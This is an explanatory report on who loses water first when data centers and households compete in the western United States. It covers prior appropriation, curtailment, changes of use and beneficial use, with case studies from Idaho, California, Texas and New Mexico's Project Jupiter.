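# Who loses water first when data centers and households compete for it: the law of the western United States

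## How does water reach a data center, and who can cut it off?

A data center is a building or campus full of computer servers that run day and night. The servers give off heat, and many operators use water to remove it. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, a Pacific Institute brief (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), lists Texas, California, Oregon, Arizona, Washington and Nevada among the fifteen states that made up 80% of the country's data center power demand in 2023. It also cites a Bloomberg analysis that found two-thirds of the data centers built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress. Most of these data centers buy their water from the same city systems that supply homes.

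A mix of laws and contracts determines who goes short when there isn't enough water for everyone. Western states rank water-right holders mainly by prior appropriation, the doctrine that the first person to put water to use has the first claim to it. Some statutes favor particular uses, such as drinking and washing, regardless of how old the right is. Cities also have drought ordinances, and utilities sign contracts with their largest customers. Which of these rules apply to a data center depends on where it gets its water, and its cooling system determines how much water is at stake.

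### Cooling with water and cooling with air

Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, and the equipment fails if that heat isn't removed. According to UC Davis, the next generation of AI chips, each smaller than a palm, will give off about 2,000 watts apiece, roughly as much as a space heater.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, a study of data centers and public water systems, divide cooling into two stages. The first moves heat from the servers to a heat exchanger elsewhere in the building, using air or a liquid in sealed pipes, and consumes no water. The second releases the heat outdoors, by either evaporative or dry cooling. In evaporative cooling, warm water runs down through a tower while air passes over it. Some of the water evaporates, carrying heat away, and must be constantly replaced. In dry cooling, the heat passes to the outside air through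 something like a car radiator, which needs no water but uses more electricity. Han and colleagues cite company disclosures that water-cooled data centers use 25 to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, and that the difference is largest in summer, when the power grid is also under most strain. Many operators now combine the two methods, using dry cooling for most of the year and adding evaporation on hot days.

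The phrase "closed loop" often causes confusion. It usually refers to the sealed pipes of the first cooling stage, which still have to release their heat somewhere. In *Water and Datacenters*, a presentation to New Mexico legislators for the conservation group Western Resource Advocates, Bean (2026) noted that the phrase does not refer to a specific technology and need not mean low water use. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a federal energy laboratory, cools its own computing center with such a loop, as NLR's *Data Center Cooling System* explains. When the weather allows, warm water from the servers first goes to a dry cooler. Any remaining heat passes into a second, open loop that feeds cooling towers, which need a continuous supply of water.

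A data center can need large volumes of water even if its cooling system is a closed loop. Han and colleagues describe an Indiana data center, still under construction, whose owner advertises a closed-loop system that recirculates the same water but has secured 8 million gallons per day (MGD) of city capacity for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather. Other closed loops use little water. Oracle (2026) describes one that is also non-evaporative, much like a home air conditioner. A planning official who sees "closed loop" on an application therefore knows very little about the project's water use until the applicant says how the loop itself is cooled.

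### Water taken and water used up

Withdrawal is all the water that a user takes from a source. Consumption, or consumptive use, is the part that does not go back, which at a data center is mostly water that evaporates. The difference matters in a dry basin because users often depend on water that others have already used and returned. Water from a household shower goes to a treatment plant, and from there it can return to a river or go to another customer. Water that evaporates from a cooling tower is lost to everyone else in the basin.

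Han and colleagues estimate that data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with about 12% for other customers of public water systems. At those rates, a city that moves 1 million gallons a day from its ordinary customers to a data center gets back about 250,000 gallons a day instead of 880,000.

The 75% describes a typical site fairly well, but individual sites vary widely. Han and colleagues used reports from twelve operators. Five gave enough information to calculate a ratio, which ranged from 72% to 91%, and the study assigned 75% to the other seven based on outside sources. Cooley and Shimabuku found a median of 74% across 36 individual sites, but the average was 59% and the range was 10% to 94%, probably because some sites cool with air or return most of their water. The 12% is also an average, and a desert city with irrigated lawns would likely be above it.

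### Small nationally, large in some towns

U.S. data centers directly used about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, up from 5.6 billion in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. That is about 52,000 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons), or 47 million gallons a day (MGD). The briefing also repeats an estimate that data centers account for about 2% of all U.S. water consumption, which seems too high given its own total. Han and colleagues put consumption by the customers of public water systems at 4,219 MGD. Data centers' 47 MGD is around 1% of that, and total U.S. consumption also includes farms and power plants.

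These totals leave out the water that power plants consume to generate data centers' electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) puts that indirect use at nearly 800 billion liters (211 billion gallons) in 2023, about twelve times the direct use. But most of the power plants' water is not drinking water, as Han and colleagues note, so it seldom competes with households for a city's treated supply.

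The 2023 total is almost certainly too low for 2026. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the Berkeley laboratory's update, revised the electricity estimates but gave no new water total. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, cites an estimate of 39 billion gallons for 2025 and compares it with the 2,500 billion gallons that utilities lose to leaks each year. Han and colleagues project that data centers will consume 60 to 110 billion gallons in 2030 if their water efficiency does not improve, and perhaps half that if it improves quickly.

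Data centers' share of national water use is a poor guide to their share in any one town. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers consumed roughly 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40% of the city's consumptive use, according to Anderson and Stellato's *Thirst for Data*, a survey of state legislation from the University of Colorado's Getches-Wilkinson Center. That is about 3% of the water that all U.S. data centers used directly in 2023.

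How much water an ordinary data center uses is disputed. The Data Center Coalition cites a Virginia legislative audit in which 83% of data centers used no more water than a large office building. But 91% of the 65 sites in Cooley and Shimabuku's worldwide sample withdrew more than the average large office building, which takes 18,000 gallons a day. The median site took 121,000 gallons a day and the largest 3.9 million. Their sample comes mostly from Google's and Microsoft's reports, so it leans toward big facilities, which are also the most likely to matter in a shortage.

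### Four routes to water

Data centers get most of their water through a connection to the city's pipes. The Congressional Research Service puts the share at 97%. That figure comes from *U.S. Water-Related Expenditures for Data Centers* (2025), a press release from the market research firm Bluefield Research, which applied it only to "major data center operators." From company reports, Han and colleagues could establish the municipal share for six operators, and it ranged from about 94% to 100%. City water is clean enough for most cooling equipment, and joining an existing system usually takes fewer steps than developing a new supply.

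A company can instead pump from its own well or divert from a river under its own right. It must then build the infrastructure, often treat the water, and get a state or local permit where the law requires one. A few data centers use wells or plan to. The Congressional Research Service found no operating commercial data center in the country that draws its own surface water. This may change as developers move beyond city limits. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Pew Research Center count in which 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, while more than two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas.

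Outside the cities, farms hold much of the water, so a third route is to buy a farm's water right and ask the state to approve a change of use from irrigation to cooling. Where an irrigation district controls the water, the developer must also deal with the district. In Imperial County, California, a developer says it tried to take farmland out of production and move the saved water to a data center. The irrigation district refused, and the developer sued. Marana, Arizona, has barred its water department from supplying drinking water for data center cooling, but a local irrigation district is expected to provide untreated water to a proposed campus.

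The last route is reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater that a utility sells through separate pipes. Bluefield Research reports that Loudoun Water in Virginia delivers more than 800 million gallons of it a year to users including Amazon and the data center company Equinix. Using reclaimed water spares the drinking supply, but many places lack the pipes, and there may already be demand for the water from parks, golf courses or other industries. The supply can also shrink in a drought, because households that save water produce less wastewater.

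### Two decisions in a shortage

When water runs short, the state may first order some holders of water rights to take less than their rights would otherwise allow, which is called curtailment. In most of the West, the date of each right largely determines who is curtailed first. A utility that has lost water this way, or that has too little for other reasons, then decides which of its own customers to cut back.

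When a household and a data center are on the same city system, the city, not either customer, holds the place in the state's order of priority for water. The Congressional Research Service likewise says that when a data center buys from a public water system, the provider is responsible for complying with state water rights. A law that screens new applications for water rights will therefore miss many data centers. Anderson and Stellato raise this limit, noting that many of them run on municipal water that has already been appropriated.

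Suppose the state orders a city to stop taking 5 million gallons a day under one of its newer rights. If the city has older rights, a full reservoir or spare wells, its customers may not notice. If it has none of these, it has to cut water use by that amount, and the state's order does not specify whose. The city could ban lawn watering, cut every customer by the same percentage, or seek the savings from its largest industrial users.

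In many states, a public water system must serve everyone in its area if it has the capacity and the water rights. Some states let utilities set conditions or refuse certain uses, but a utility that does so may have to treat customers in similar circumstances alike. A city that wanted to cut data centers' water first would presumably need to show that they differ from its other customers in a way that justifies different treatment.

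The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs many of the West's large water projects, delivers water from federal dams and canals under contract to cities and irrigation districts. The Interior Department typically holds the state water rights for those deliveries. The Congressional Research Service looked in July 2026 for data center companies with direct contracts for this water and found none, but many data centers receive it indirectly through cities. Of 66 data centers complete or under construction in central Arizona, 47 are in the service areas of Phoenix, Tucson, Mesa or Scottsdale, which all depend on the Colorado River for a significant part of their water.

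| Route | Who usually holds the right | Who can cut the data center off |
|---|---|---|
| City supply | The city, or a federal project that supplies it | The utility; the state only indirectly, by curtailing the city's source |
| Own right or well | The company | The state, or a local groundwater authority |
| Purchased farm right | The company, once the state approves the change of use | The state; also the irrigation district, if it delivers the water |
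| Reclaimed wastewater | Usually the utility that treats it, though state law varies | The utility, within the terms of its contract |

A drought is a shortage of water that builds over months or years, as rivers, reservoirs and aquifers fall below what people are entitled to take. Both the state and the utility may then have to decide who gets water. A heat emergency is often a shortage of pipe and treatment capacity that lasts a few days, when customers want water faster than the city can clean and pump it. The utility must then choose among its customers, even if its reservoir is full and it holds the oldest right on the river.

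## How does seniority decide who is cut from a river or aquifer?

Prior appropriation ranks water rights by their priority dates. When a river runs short, the holders of the newest rights lose their water first. The holder of the oldest right gets their full amount before the holder of the next oldest gets any.

### Getting a place in line

A farmer, city or company acquires a right by diverting water, usually through a ditch, pipe or pump, and putting it to beneficial use. Beneficial use means using a reasonable amount, without waste, for a purpose the state recognizes, such as irrigation, city supply or industrial cooling. Each right covers a set quantity, either a rate of flow or a yearly volume. A city that outgrows its first right needs another one, with a later date.

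Most states now require a permit, and the priority date is typically the day the user applied for it. In Colorado, users apply to a water court instead. The Colorado Division of Water Resources then ranks each right using both the year of that application and the date the user first acted to take the water. Someone who waited years to file can rank behind a neighbor who started later but filed earlier.

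### From a call to a locked headgate

Priority dates have no effect while the river can supply everyone. Even when flows drop, Colorado curtails junior users only if a senior holder makes a priority call, according to Colorado State University Extension's *Water Rights*. A senior holder may choose not to make one. One summer Idaho Power, which generates hydropower on the Snake River, told the governor that it would not press for curtailment. That spared more than 4,000 junior users, according to East Idaho News' *Snake River water trust users won't face water curtailment in Idaho*.

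State field officials known as water commissioners handle the calls in Colorado. *South Platte River Basin Water Administration* (DeAngelis 2023), a lecture by the state's engineer for that basin, describes the process. The commissioner first checks that the caller is using water as its right allows, is not wasting any, has an accurate measuring device, and is taking everything that reaches its headgate, the gate where river water enters a ditch. The commissioner then compares the flow at the stream gauges with what right holders are asking for, allowing for losses and travel time along the river. If the call is valid, everyone upstream whose right has a later date has to stop taking water.

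An upstream user can lose water to a downstream user with an older right. In one of DeAngelis's examples, a river carries 50 cubic feet per second. The upstream ditch has an 1895 right to 75, and the downstream ditch has an 1880 right to 50, so the upstream ditch gets nothing. The cutoff date can also differ from one stretch of a river to the next. On July 23, 2007, four calls were in force on the main stem of the South Platte, with dates from January 1881 to July 1895.

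If a user ignores the order, the commissioner can lock the headgate, according to the Colorado Department of Natural Resources. Idaho's watermasters do the same job under the director of the state water department. In Texas, a senior rights holder contacts a regional office of the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) and arranges access for an investigator, according to TCEQ's *Priority Calls*. Under the Texas Water Code's *Emergency Order Concerning Water Rights*, the agency's executive director can then suspend or adjust rights in order of priority.

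### One river at three flows

Suppose a river has four water rights. A farm has an 1890 right to 60 units. A city has a 1925 right to 30 and a 1975 right to 20, and its customers currently need 40 of those 50 units. A data center has its own 2024 right to 10. A flow of 110 units meets everyone's needs. The table shows the result at lower flows, assuming that nobody has stored water and none returns to the river after use.

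| River flow | Farm (1890) | City (1925) | City (1975) | Data center (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 85 | 60 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the river carries 100 units, it is 10 units short, and the data center bears the entire shortage. At 85, the city gets 25 of the 40 units its customers need. At 50, the farm takes the whole river and is still 10 units short, and the city gets nothing from it.

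Now suppose the data center has no right of its own and buys its 10 units from the city. The city's customers need 50 units in all, exactly what the city's two rights allow. The result changes if the city uses pro rata rationing, which cuts every customer by the same percentage.

| River flow | Farm | City's total | Data center's share | Other customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 8 | 32 |
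| 85 | 60 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The data center is better off at the first two flows, and the farm is no worse off. The data center's extra water comes from the city's other customers, who get 32 units instead of 40 at the first flow and 20 instead of 25 at the second. The state allots the city the same amount in both cases. If the city cut off the data center first, its other customers would get what they got before.

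Unless a statute ranks households first, the date of a water right decides who is cut, regardless of use. A new data center with its own right is usually cut first because its right is the newest. The law firm Pillsbury, in *Structuring Water Resilience for Data Center Development*, warns developers that junior rights bring a higher risk of curtailment and more scrutiny from lenders. On the South Platte, according to DeAngelis, almost no one can divert in summer without a right from the 1860s to the 1890s. A 2024 right there would yield little in the months when cooling needs the most water. Colorado lets junior users keep diverting if they find replacement water and supply it under an approved plan.

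An industrial user with an old right can get water before users with newer rights. In 2012 the chemical company Dow, which held a 1942 right on the Brazos River in Texas, demanded that newer users be cut off so that its own right could be met, although it had 41 days of water in its reservoirs (TCEQ 2012). The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) suspended 845 newer rights, of which 716 were for irrigation, according to Texas A&M AgriLife. It exempted cities and power plants, but the courts later ruled that it had no power to do so.

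In real rivers, unlike in the example, some of the diverted water comes back. DeAngelis puts the South Platte's natural flow at about 1.4 million acre-feet a year, with another 400,000 imported from other basins. Users divert about 4 million, more than twice that combined supply, because they reuse what others return. Data centers return so little that replacing an ordinary use with a data center could leave downstream users short even if withdrawals stayed the same.

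### Idaho shuts its newer wells

The western snowpack on April 1, 2026 was a record low, according to USDA's *Record Low April 1 Snowpack across Western U.S. Means Impending Water Shortages* (2026). Six weeks later, Idaho ordered hundreds of well owners to stop pumping. The senior rights in the case belong to seven canal companies and irrigation districts that draw on the Snake River. In 2005 they made a delivery call, a demand for the water their rights entitle them to, against newer wells. They argued that the pumping depleted the Eastern Snake Plain Aquifer and the river connected to it. The state now calculates each year how much harm the wells do, according to the Idaho Department of Water Resources' *SWC Delivery Call Overview*.

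The May 14 order applied to groundwater rights newer than October 11, 1900. It covered agricultural, commercial, industrial and municipal wells but exempted small domestic uses. Owners could keep pumping if they took part in an approved mitigation plan, which requires them to offset the harm, for example by pumping less. The 924 rights included some held by the city of Chubbuck, the food company J.R. Simplot and a school district (East Idaho News, *Curtailment order targets 924 groundwater rights across eastern Idaho*, 2026). A data center with a new well in the area would also have had to mitigate or stop pumping.

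A mitigation plan can reduce a full cutoff to a partial one. The school district told East Idaho News that because it belonged to a groundwater district with a plan, it had to cut its use by 25% and could do so by watering its lawns less. Its facilities director said that without that membership, it would have had no access to the water this year.

The state later added six rights to the list, for a total of 930. By August 17, users had curtailed 336 of them, and the state had found curtailment unnecessary for 514, according to the Idaho Department of Water Resources' *Eastern Snake Plain Aquifer Area of Common Ground Water Supply* (2026). Some of the 514 belonged to owners who had joined a plan, and others had no well. The remaining 80 cases were still open. Some of the 336 curtailed rights were for wells that nobody was using, so curtailing them stopped no pumping.

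Shutting wells also refills a river slowly. In July the department forecast that the senior users would be 741,100 acre-feet short for the season. It calculated that shutting the area's wells with rights newer than the 1900 cutoff would add only 78,500 acre-feet to the relevant stretch of river by the end of September (*Order Revising April 2026 Forecast Supply*, 2026), about a tenth of the shortage. The department kept the curtailment in force to recover as much water as it could.

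### Stored water

Stored water can matter more than a right's priority date. The Idaho department expected one of the seven senior users, A&B Irrigation District, to get no natural river flow from July through October. But A&B had about 106,000 acre-feet in storage, more than its season's demand of about 76,000, so it had no shortage. Twin Falls Canal Company, whose right set the 1900 cutoff, was about 289,000 acre-feet short. In the river example, a full reservoir could supply the city and its data center through a summer when the river carried only 50 units.

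People with a claim to stored water generally keep that claim as the water travels down a river, so others may not take it just because it flows past their intakes. In February 2026, the State Water Board (2026), California's water-rights regulator, ordered a group of users in the Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta watershed to stop diverting, even where water was still flowing past them. State and federal projects were releasing stored water at the time to maintain flows and water quality in the Delta.

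When California curtailed Delta users under its 2021 emergency rules, the orders did not apply to stored water that users received under contract, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. A city with such a contract could therefore lose its right to the river's natural flow and still have water to sell to a data center.

### Tribal and federal rights

Tribes and federal agencies can hold water rights that date from before they first used the water. In *Winters v. United States* (1908), the Supreme Court ruled that the agreement creating the Fort Belknap Indian Reservation in Montana had implicitly reserved water for it. These rights date from the creation of the reservation or earlier, and a tribe does not lose them by leaving the water unused. A tribe that begins using its water today can therefore rank ahead of a city that has drawn on the river for a century. *Managing Water Scarcity*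 (Green Nylen, Owen and Harder, 2023), a study of curtailment from the University of California, Berkeley, reports that tribes hold the most senior rights in parts of Oregon and Washington.

The same doctrine covers other land the federal government has set aside, but it is not always clear whether a state can curtail a federal right. Idaho's 2026 list included a right dated 1950 that the U.S. Department of Energy holds for the Idaho National Laboratory. In its *Amended Petition for Reconsideration and Request for Hearing* (2026), the department objected, citing a 1990 agreement with the state that settled its claims under state and federal law. That agreement fixed the quantities but left open whether Idaho's water director could administer the federal rights.

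The dispute ended without an answer. The Energy Department joined a groundwater district with a mitigation plan, and Idaho withdrew the curtailment ten days later in its *Order Rescinding 2026 Curtailment of DOE Water Right No. 34-10901* (2026). The question could come up again because the department has chosen the laboratory as one of four federal sites where it plans to invite private companies to build AI data centers. If a data center there used water under the laboratory's right, Idaho might not be able to cut it off by priority date.

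### Calls that would achieve nothing

A state will usually not shut off a junior user if the water would never reach the senior user in time to be useful. Lawyers call the senior user's demand a futile call in that case. For example, a dry riverbed can soak up the extra water, or the junior user may be on a tributary that no longer reaches the main river. Colorado's commissioners check for this before they act on a call. TCEQ (2022) investigated a call on the Colorado River in Texas and found that the flow declined with distance downstream from a reservoir and that the water at the caller's location stood in pools with no flow. A junior data center far up such a river might therefore keep its water even when a senior user downstream is short.

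### Groundwater that does not follow dates

Idaho ranks wells and river diversions together, but other states treat some or all of their groundwater separately. Colorado's priority system includes wells that draw on water connected to streams, but the state puts other groundwater in a separate category, according to the Colorado Department of Natural Resources.

In Texas, the priority system applies to surface water but not to groundwater. Under the rule of capture, landowners may generally pump the water beneath their land even if a neighbor's well runs dry. The Texas Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Houston & Texas Central Railway v. East* (1904), holding that a railroad owed nothing to a homeowner whose well dried up after the railroad dug a large well nearby to supply its locomotives and workshops.

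Local groundwater districts now limit pumping in much of Texas, and some protect historic users. Where historic users have no such protection, a data center's well does not rank behind older wells just because it is new. If the data center instead took water from a Texas river under a new permit, it would rank behind most other users of the river.

### How often do calls happen?

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) handled 32 priority calls between 2009 and 2018, or about three a year, according to its *Authority to Protect Public Health, Safety, and Welfare During Droughts* (2021). It suspended or reduced junior rights in response to many of the calls, but not all. Calls can affect even old rights. In 2011, TCEQ suspended some non-municipal rights on the Neches River with priority dates as early as August 1913, according to its *Priority Call Amended in the Neches River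 Basin* (2012).

In other places curtailment happens every year. Green Nylen and colleagues found that by early summer some rivers in eastern Oregon are usually too low to supply junior rights. Seasonal cuts are also common in many parts of Colorado and in some watersheds in Idaho, Washington and Nevada. Where the practice is well established, a phone call from the watermaster may be enough. New Mexico has a full set of curtailment rules but rarely uses them, even in serious shortages. A 2024 priority date is therefore a much bigger disadvantage on the South Platte than on a river where senior users don't demand that junior users be cut off.

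### How California decides when to curtail

California's State Water Board can begin curtailing rights without a call. It estimates how much natural flow a watershed will have and compares it with what users want to divert, starting with the most senior. Stormwater's *Senior Water Rights Curtailed in California* describes an earlier version of the method, used during a drought. Staff sorted monthly diversion records by watershed, type of right and date, excluded water that hydropower plants divert and return, and looked for the point at which demand exceeded supply. At one stage of the drought, the board had notified holders of 8,721 junior rights and 276 senior ones in the Delta and its watersheds that there was not enough water for them.

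California's order of priority is unusual because owners of land beside a stream can have riparian rights, which come with the land and do not depend on who used the water first. Under the 2021 Delta rules, the State Water Board presumed that these rights were the most senior unless there was evidence to the contrary, according to Downey Brand's *State Water Board Issues Emergency Regulations for Curtailments in Delta Watershed*. The board often reruns its Delta calculation as supply forecasts change.

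The board also curtails users to protect fish, and then even an early priority date may not protect a user. On June 9, 2026, it reinstated curtailments for all surface water rights in the Scott River watershed, near the Oregon border, because the flow had dropped below the required minimum (State Water Board, 2026).

Green Nylen and colleagues found that the board often acted late. It relied mainly on emergency regulations, which it could adopt only if the governor had proclaimed a drought emergency or a critically dry year had followed at least two years of below-normal conditions. It had to draft the rules, take comments and get another state office's approval before it could order anyone to stop taking water. On the upper Russian River in 2021, the board told many users in late May that there was no water for them but did not issue curtailment orders until August 2. Those rules allowed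 exceptions for minimum human health and safety needs.

Enforcement was weak as well. In August 2022, about 80 users who shared a 1912 right on the Shasta River defied a curtailment order and took more than half of the river's flow for over a week. Board staff went to the site and told them to turn off their pumps, but the users refused. Unlike most of its counterparts in other western states, the board had no authority to shut off the pumps itself. It imposed the maximum fine, $4,000, or about $50 per user.

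## Can a data center buy a place at the front of the line?

A data center can often move up the line by buying an old water right, because the right normally keeps its priority date when it changes hands. The buyer of a farm's 1890 right would rank ahead of a city whose rights date from 1925. But the farm held the right for irrigation, so the buyer generally needs state approval for a change of use before cooling servers with the water. The state will usually approve only as much as the buyer can take without leaving other users short.

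In the river example, a data center with its own 2024 right got nothing when the river carried 85 units. If it had instead bought 10 of the farm's 60 units, it would have received all 10, the farm would have received 50, and the city would still have received 25 of the 40 units its customers need. The sale would not have reduced the city's share, but its households would have been short of water while the data center had all it needed.

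### What the state checks

*Emergency Verified Petition for Writ of Mandamus and Request for Stay* (2026), filed by the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, in a case described below, describes New Mexico's procedure for changing a water right. The owner applies to the State Engineer, the official who administers water rights, and publishes a notice. Other right holders can protest that the change would impair their rights. Anyone else who protests must show that the change would affect them substantially and specifically. If anyone protests, the State Engineer can refuse the application outright or hold a hearing, where both sides present evidence and cross-examine witnesses.

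The main test is the no-injury rule, which says a change of use must not leave other right holders, junior or senior, with less water than they would otherwise have had. For example, if someone with a 1950 right depends on water that a farm with an older right returns to the river upstream, the farm can't sell that water to a buyer who will evaporate it. In *Farmers Highline Canal & Reservoir Co. v. City of Golden* (1954), the Colorado Supreme Court held that a city could buy irrigation rights for its water supply only if the change didn't harm other users of the stream, particularly junior ones.

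States apply the rule largely by limiting the buyer to the farm's past consumptive use. Under Wyoming's unusually explicit statute, the buyer may not divert more water than the farm historically did, consume more, or return less. The limit is based on the farm's actual use over a period of years, which may be well below the maximum on its permit. People in the business call the difference "paper water," and a developer who pays for it may get nothing usable.

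Many states also ask whether the change would harm the public. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026), Utah's State Engineer, Teresa Wilhelmsen, says the factors she can consider include how much water is available, how much the old and new uses would divert and deplete, whether the project is feasible, whether the applicant can pay for it, and any detriment to the public welfare. In New Mexico, public welfare includes compliance with the agreements that divide rivers between states, according to testimony by the State Engineer's general counsel, Nat Chakeres. Colorado's water courts generally cannot refuse a change just because it would be bad for the public.

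### How much of a farm's water can evaporate?

Suppose a farm diverts 300 acre-feet of water a year. Its crops and soil consume 180, and the other 120 returns to the river, where people downstream use it. A data center buys the farm's water right, and the farm stops irrigating the land. The table compares three ways of using the water. Two of them assume that the data center evaporates 75% of what it withdraws, the typical share that Han and colleagues estimated.

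| Use | Diverted | Consumed | Returned | Effect on the river downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm, before the sale | 300 | 180 | 120 | |
| Data center takes the full 300 | 300 | 225 | 75 | 45 acre-feet less |
| Data center takes 240 | 240 | 180 | 60 | No change |
| Data center takes 180 and returns none | 180 | 180 | 0 | No change |

If the data center diverts exactly what the farm did, downstream users lose 45 acre-feet a year. To avoid that, it must evaporate no more than 180 acre-feet a year and leave the rest in the river. That amount could be enough for a real data center. *Data Centers and Water Use* (Chakeres, 2026), a presentation to state legislators, reports that Meta's site at Los Lunas, New Mexico, uses an average of 213.4 acre-feet a year. If the site evaporates 75% of that, it consumes about 160.

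Even if a data center uses no more water in a year than the farm whose right it bought, the change can leave other users short. A farm irrigates for perhaps seven months, while a data center runs all year. Some of the farm's water also seeps back to the river weeks or months later, when a downstream user may rely on it. A state may therefore require the buyer to return water at particular times and places, or to limit what it takes each month. A buyer whose right yields water only in the irrigation season will need storage or another source for the rest of the year.

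### Is evaporative cooling a waste of water?

A change of use must also pass the beneficial-use test. Data center cooling normally qualifies, but the applicant has to say what the water is for. One company applied for 54,000 acre-feet of groundwater a year from New Mexico's San Augustin Basin. It listed nearly every kind of purpose but left the specific use blank, according to Grant County Beat's *Denial of underground water permit in San Augustin Basin is affirmed*. The company was seeking new water, but a developer who buys farm rights before settling on a design could face the same objection.

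Because beneficial use excludes waste, an opponent could object to evaporating water in a desert when the data center could cool its servers with air. Courts have made this argument fairly hard to win. In *Tulare Irrigation District v. Lindsay-Strathmore Irrigation District* (1935), the California Supreme Court said that a user need not adopt the most scientific method available. Following local custom is enough, as long as the custom doesn't involve unnecessary waste. Washington's Supreme Court similarly required reasonable, but not absolute, efficiency in *Department of Ecology v. Grimes* (1993).

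The *Tulare* court also said that a use can be reasonable when water is plentiful and wasteful when it is scarce. It rejected flooding fields in winter to kill gophers because the area was too short of water. In a later case, *Imperial Irrigation District v. State Water Resources Control Board* (1990), a California appeals court upheld a finding that the district was wasting water through practices such as letting canals spill and too much water run off fields. State regulators had found practical ways to save a large volume, and the excess water was helping to flood farmland beside the Salton Sea. The regulators ordered the district to conserve, but the district kept its water right and continued to deliver water.

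Under these rulings, an opponent would probably need evidence that the data center uses far more water than similar sites nearby and that dry cooling is practical there. The data center would have a better defense than the owner of a leaking canal, because the water it loses to evaporation does the cooling. It could also argue that dry cooling uses more electricity. The opponent's case would be stronger in a dry basin where most new data centers already use dry cooling. Without a statute, though, a court would probably be reluctant to rule that ordinary evaporative cooling is waste.

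Oklahoma has passed a statute, SB 259, that classes groundwater for data center cooling as waste unless the facility uses low-consumption, closed-loop technology, according to the newsletter Western States Water (2026). An opponent no longer has to prove that the practice is unreasonable, at least for groundwater. Idaho's 2026 statute instead restricts new data centers' cooling systems and water sources.

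### Project Jupiter: a new use or an old one?

Project Jupiter is a data center campus under construction in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, for Oracle and OpenAI. Its developers hope to invest $165 billion. According to the application filed with the state, a company called Santa Teresa Capital owns the water right and sells water to the project. Michigan Public's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves*, an NPR report, instead says the project purchased its water rights from a sod farm.

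The right allows Santa Teresa Capital to pump 2,400 acre-feet a year and has a priority date of September 13, 1971. Much of the later dispute concerned the uses the permit allows. The company had used the water to grow turf, but the permit also covers municipal, industrial, commercial and recreational uses across about 32,000 acres.

On October 21, 2025, Santa Teresa Capital told the State Engineer that three of its wells had failed. The two still working were supplying the sod farm and Project Jupiter's construction site but couldn't produce enough for both. The company asked for emergency permission to drill a replacement within 100 feet of one failed well. Without it, the company wrote, the farm would lose turf and the construction project would suffer costly delays. The State Engineer approved the request two days later.

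The public notice appeared on November 21, and the Center for Biological Diversity protested in January. By late August the State Engineer had not scheduled a hearing. Public meter readings, which began in April 2026, showed that the new well had pumped more than 103 million gallons, or about 316 acre-feet. The well it replaced had averaged 117 acre-feet a year over the previous decade. The new well's total is more than nine times the 11 million gallons that Oracle says the finished campus's cooling and power systems will use and recirculate.

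On August 20 the Center petitioned the New Mexico Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes an official carry out a legal duty. Three days later the court suspended the emergency authorization while it considered the case. All five justices agreed, but they gave no reasons in the court's *Order* (2026).

#### The arguments

The Center argued that the State Engineer had skipped the notice and hearing that a change of use requires. New Mexico lets an owner drill a replacement well before a hearing if waiting would cause crop loss or other serious economic loss. In the Center's view, this exception covers only the well's location and exists to keep an established use going. The Center said it would not have objected to an emergency well for the sod farm alone, but it argued that Santa Teresa Capital wanted to supply a new customer.

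State Engineer Elizabeth Anderson had told NPR that the project was taking an existing right and "using it for something else." She said this would not take water away from farmers. The Center quoted her words as an admission that the use had changed, but her office's legal position was that it had not. Chakeres said the right had "been permitted for water sales to construction projects" in the area for decades, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *New Mexico attorney general backs environmental groups in Project Jupiter battle*. He also said everyone challenging the office's actions would get a full and fair hearing.

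New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sided with the Center, arguing that there was no emergency and that the State Engineer could not avoid review indefinitely by failing to schedule a hearing. *New Mexico AG backs environmental groups challenging Project Jupiter* (Bowling, 2026) reports that Torrez also accused the office of ignoring its own guidelines.

The two sides disagree about whether the permit or the owner's actual practice defines a water right's use. If the permit defines it, Santa Teresa Capital can switch from watering turf to supplying a building site, and perhaps to cooling servers, without applying for a change of use. No application would then prompt the state to compare the new consumption with the old. A developer might therefore prefer a right with a broad permit to one with an earlier priority date.

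On September 17 the court rejected the Center's petition and a separate challenge to the project's air permit, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026). The site regained its access to the groundwater, according to Kinsey's *Water can flow again for construction of massive Project Jupiter data center* (2026). A refusal of mandamus doesn't necessarily mean that the official acted lawfully, because a court can refuse it when the petitioner has another remedy, such as an administrative hearing followed by an appeal.

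#### How good is the right?

Santa Teresa Capital has recently pumped less water than its permit allows. Meter records in the Center's protest show an average of 1,528 acre-feet a year over the past decade and 1,222 over the past five years, with a peak of 2,089 in 2019. These figures measure pumping, and consumption would be lower because some irrigation water sinks back into the ground. The developers say the project will use less than the sod farm historically did. If they are right and the farm cuts back as the data center grows, total pumping could fall.

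The right would also offer little protection if New Mexico enforced priority dates there. Farmers in the Elephant Butte Irrigation District hold rights dating from 1903, so the 1971 right ranks far behind theirs. The Center warns in its protest that several cities in the area also depend on rights newer than 1903. In a severe shortage, the state could cut off the data center and those cities while the farmers kept pumping.

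On May 26, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court approved a settlement of Texas's claim that New Mexico's wells were depleting the Rio Grande. According to the Center, New Mexico must reduce groundwater pumping in Doña Ana County by 18,200 acre-feet a year within ten years. The state plans to buy and retire water rights from willing sellers, even as a new user starts pumping.

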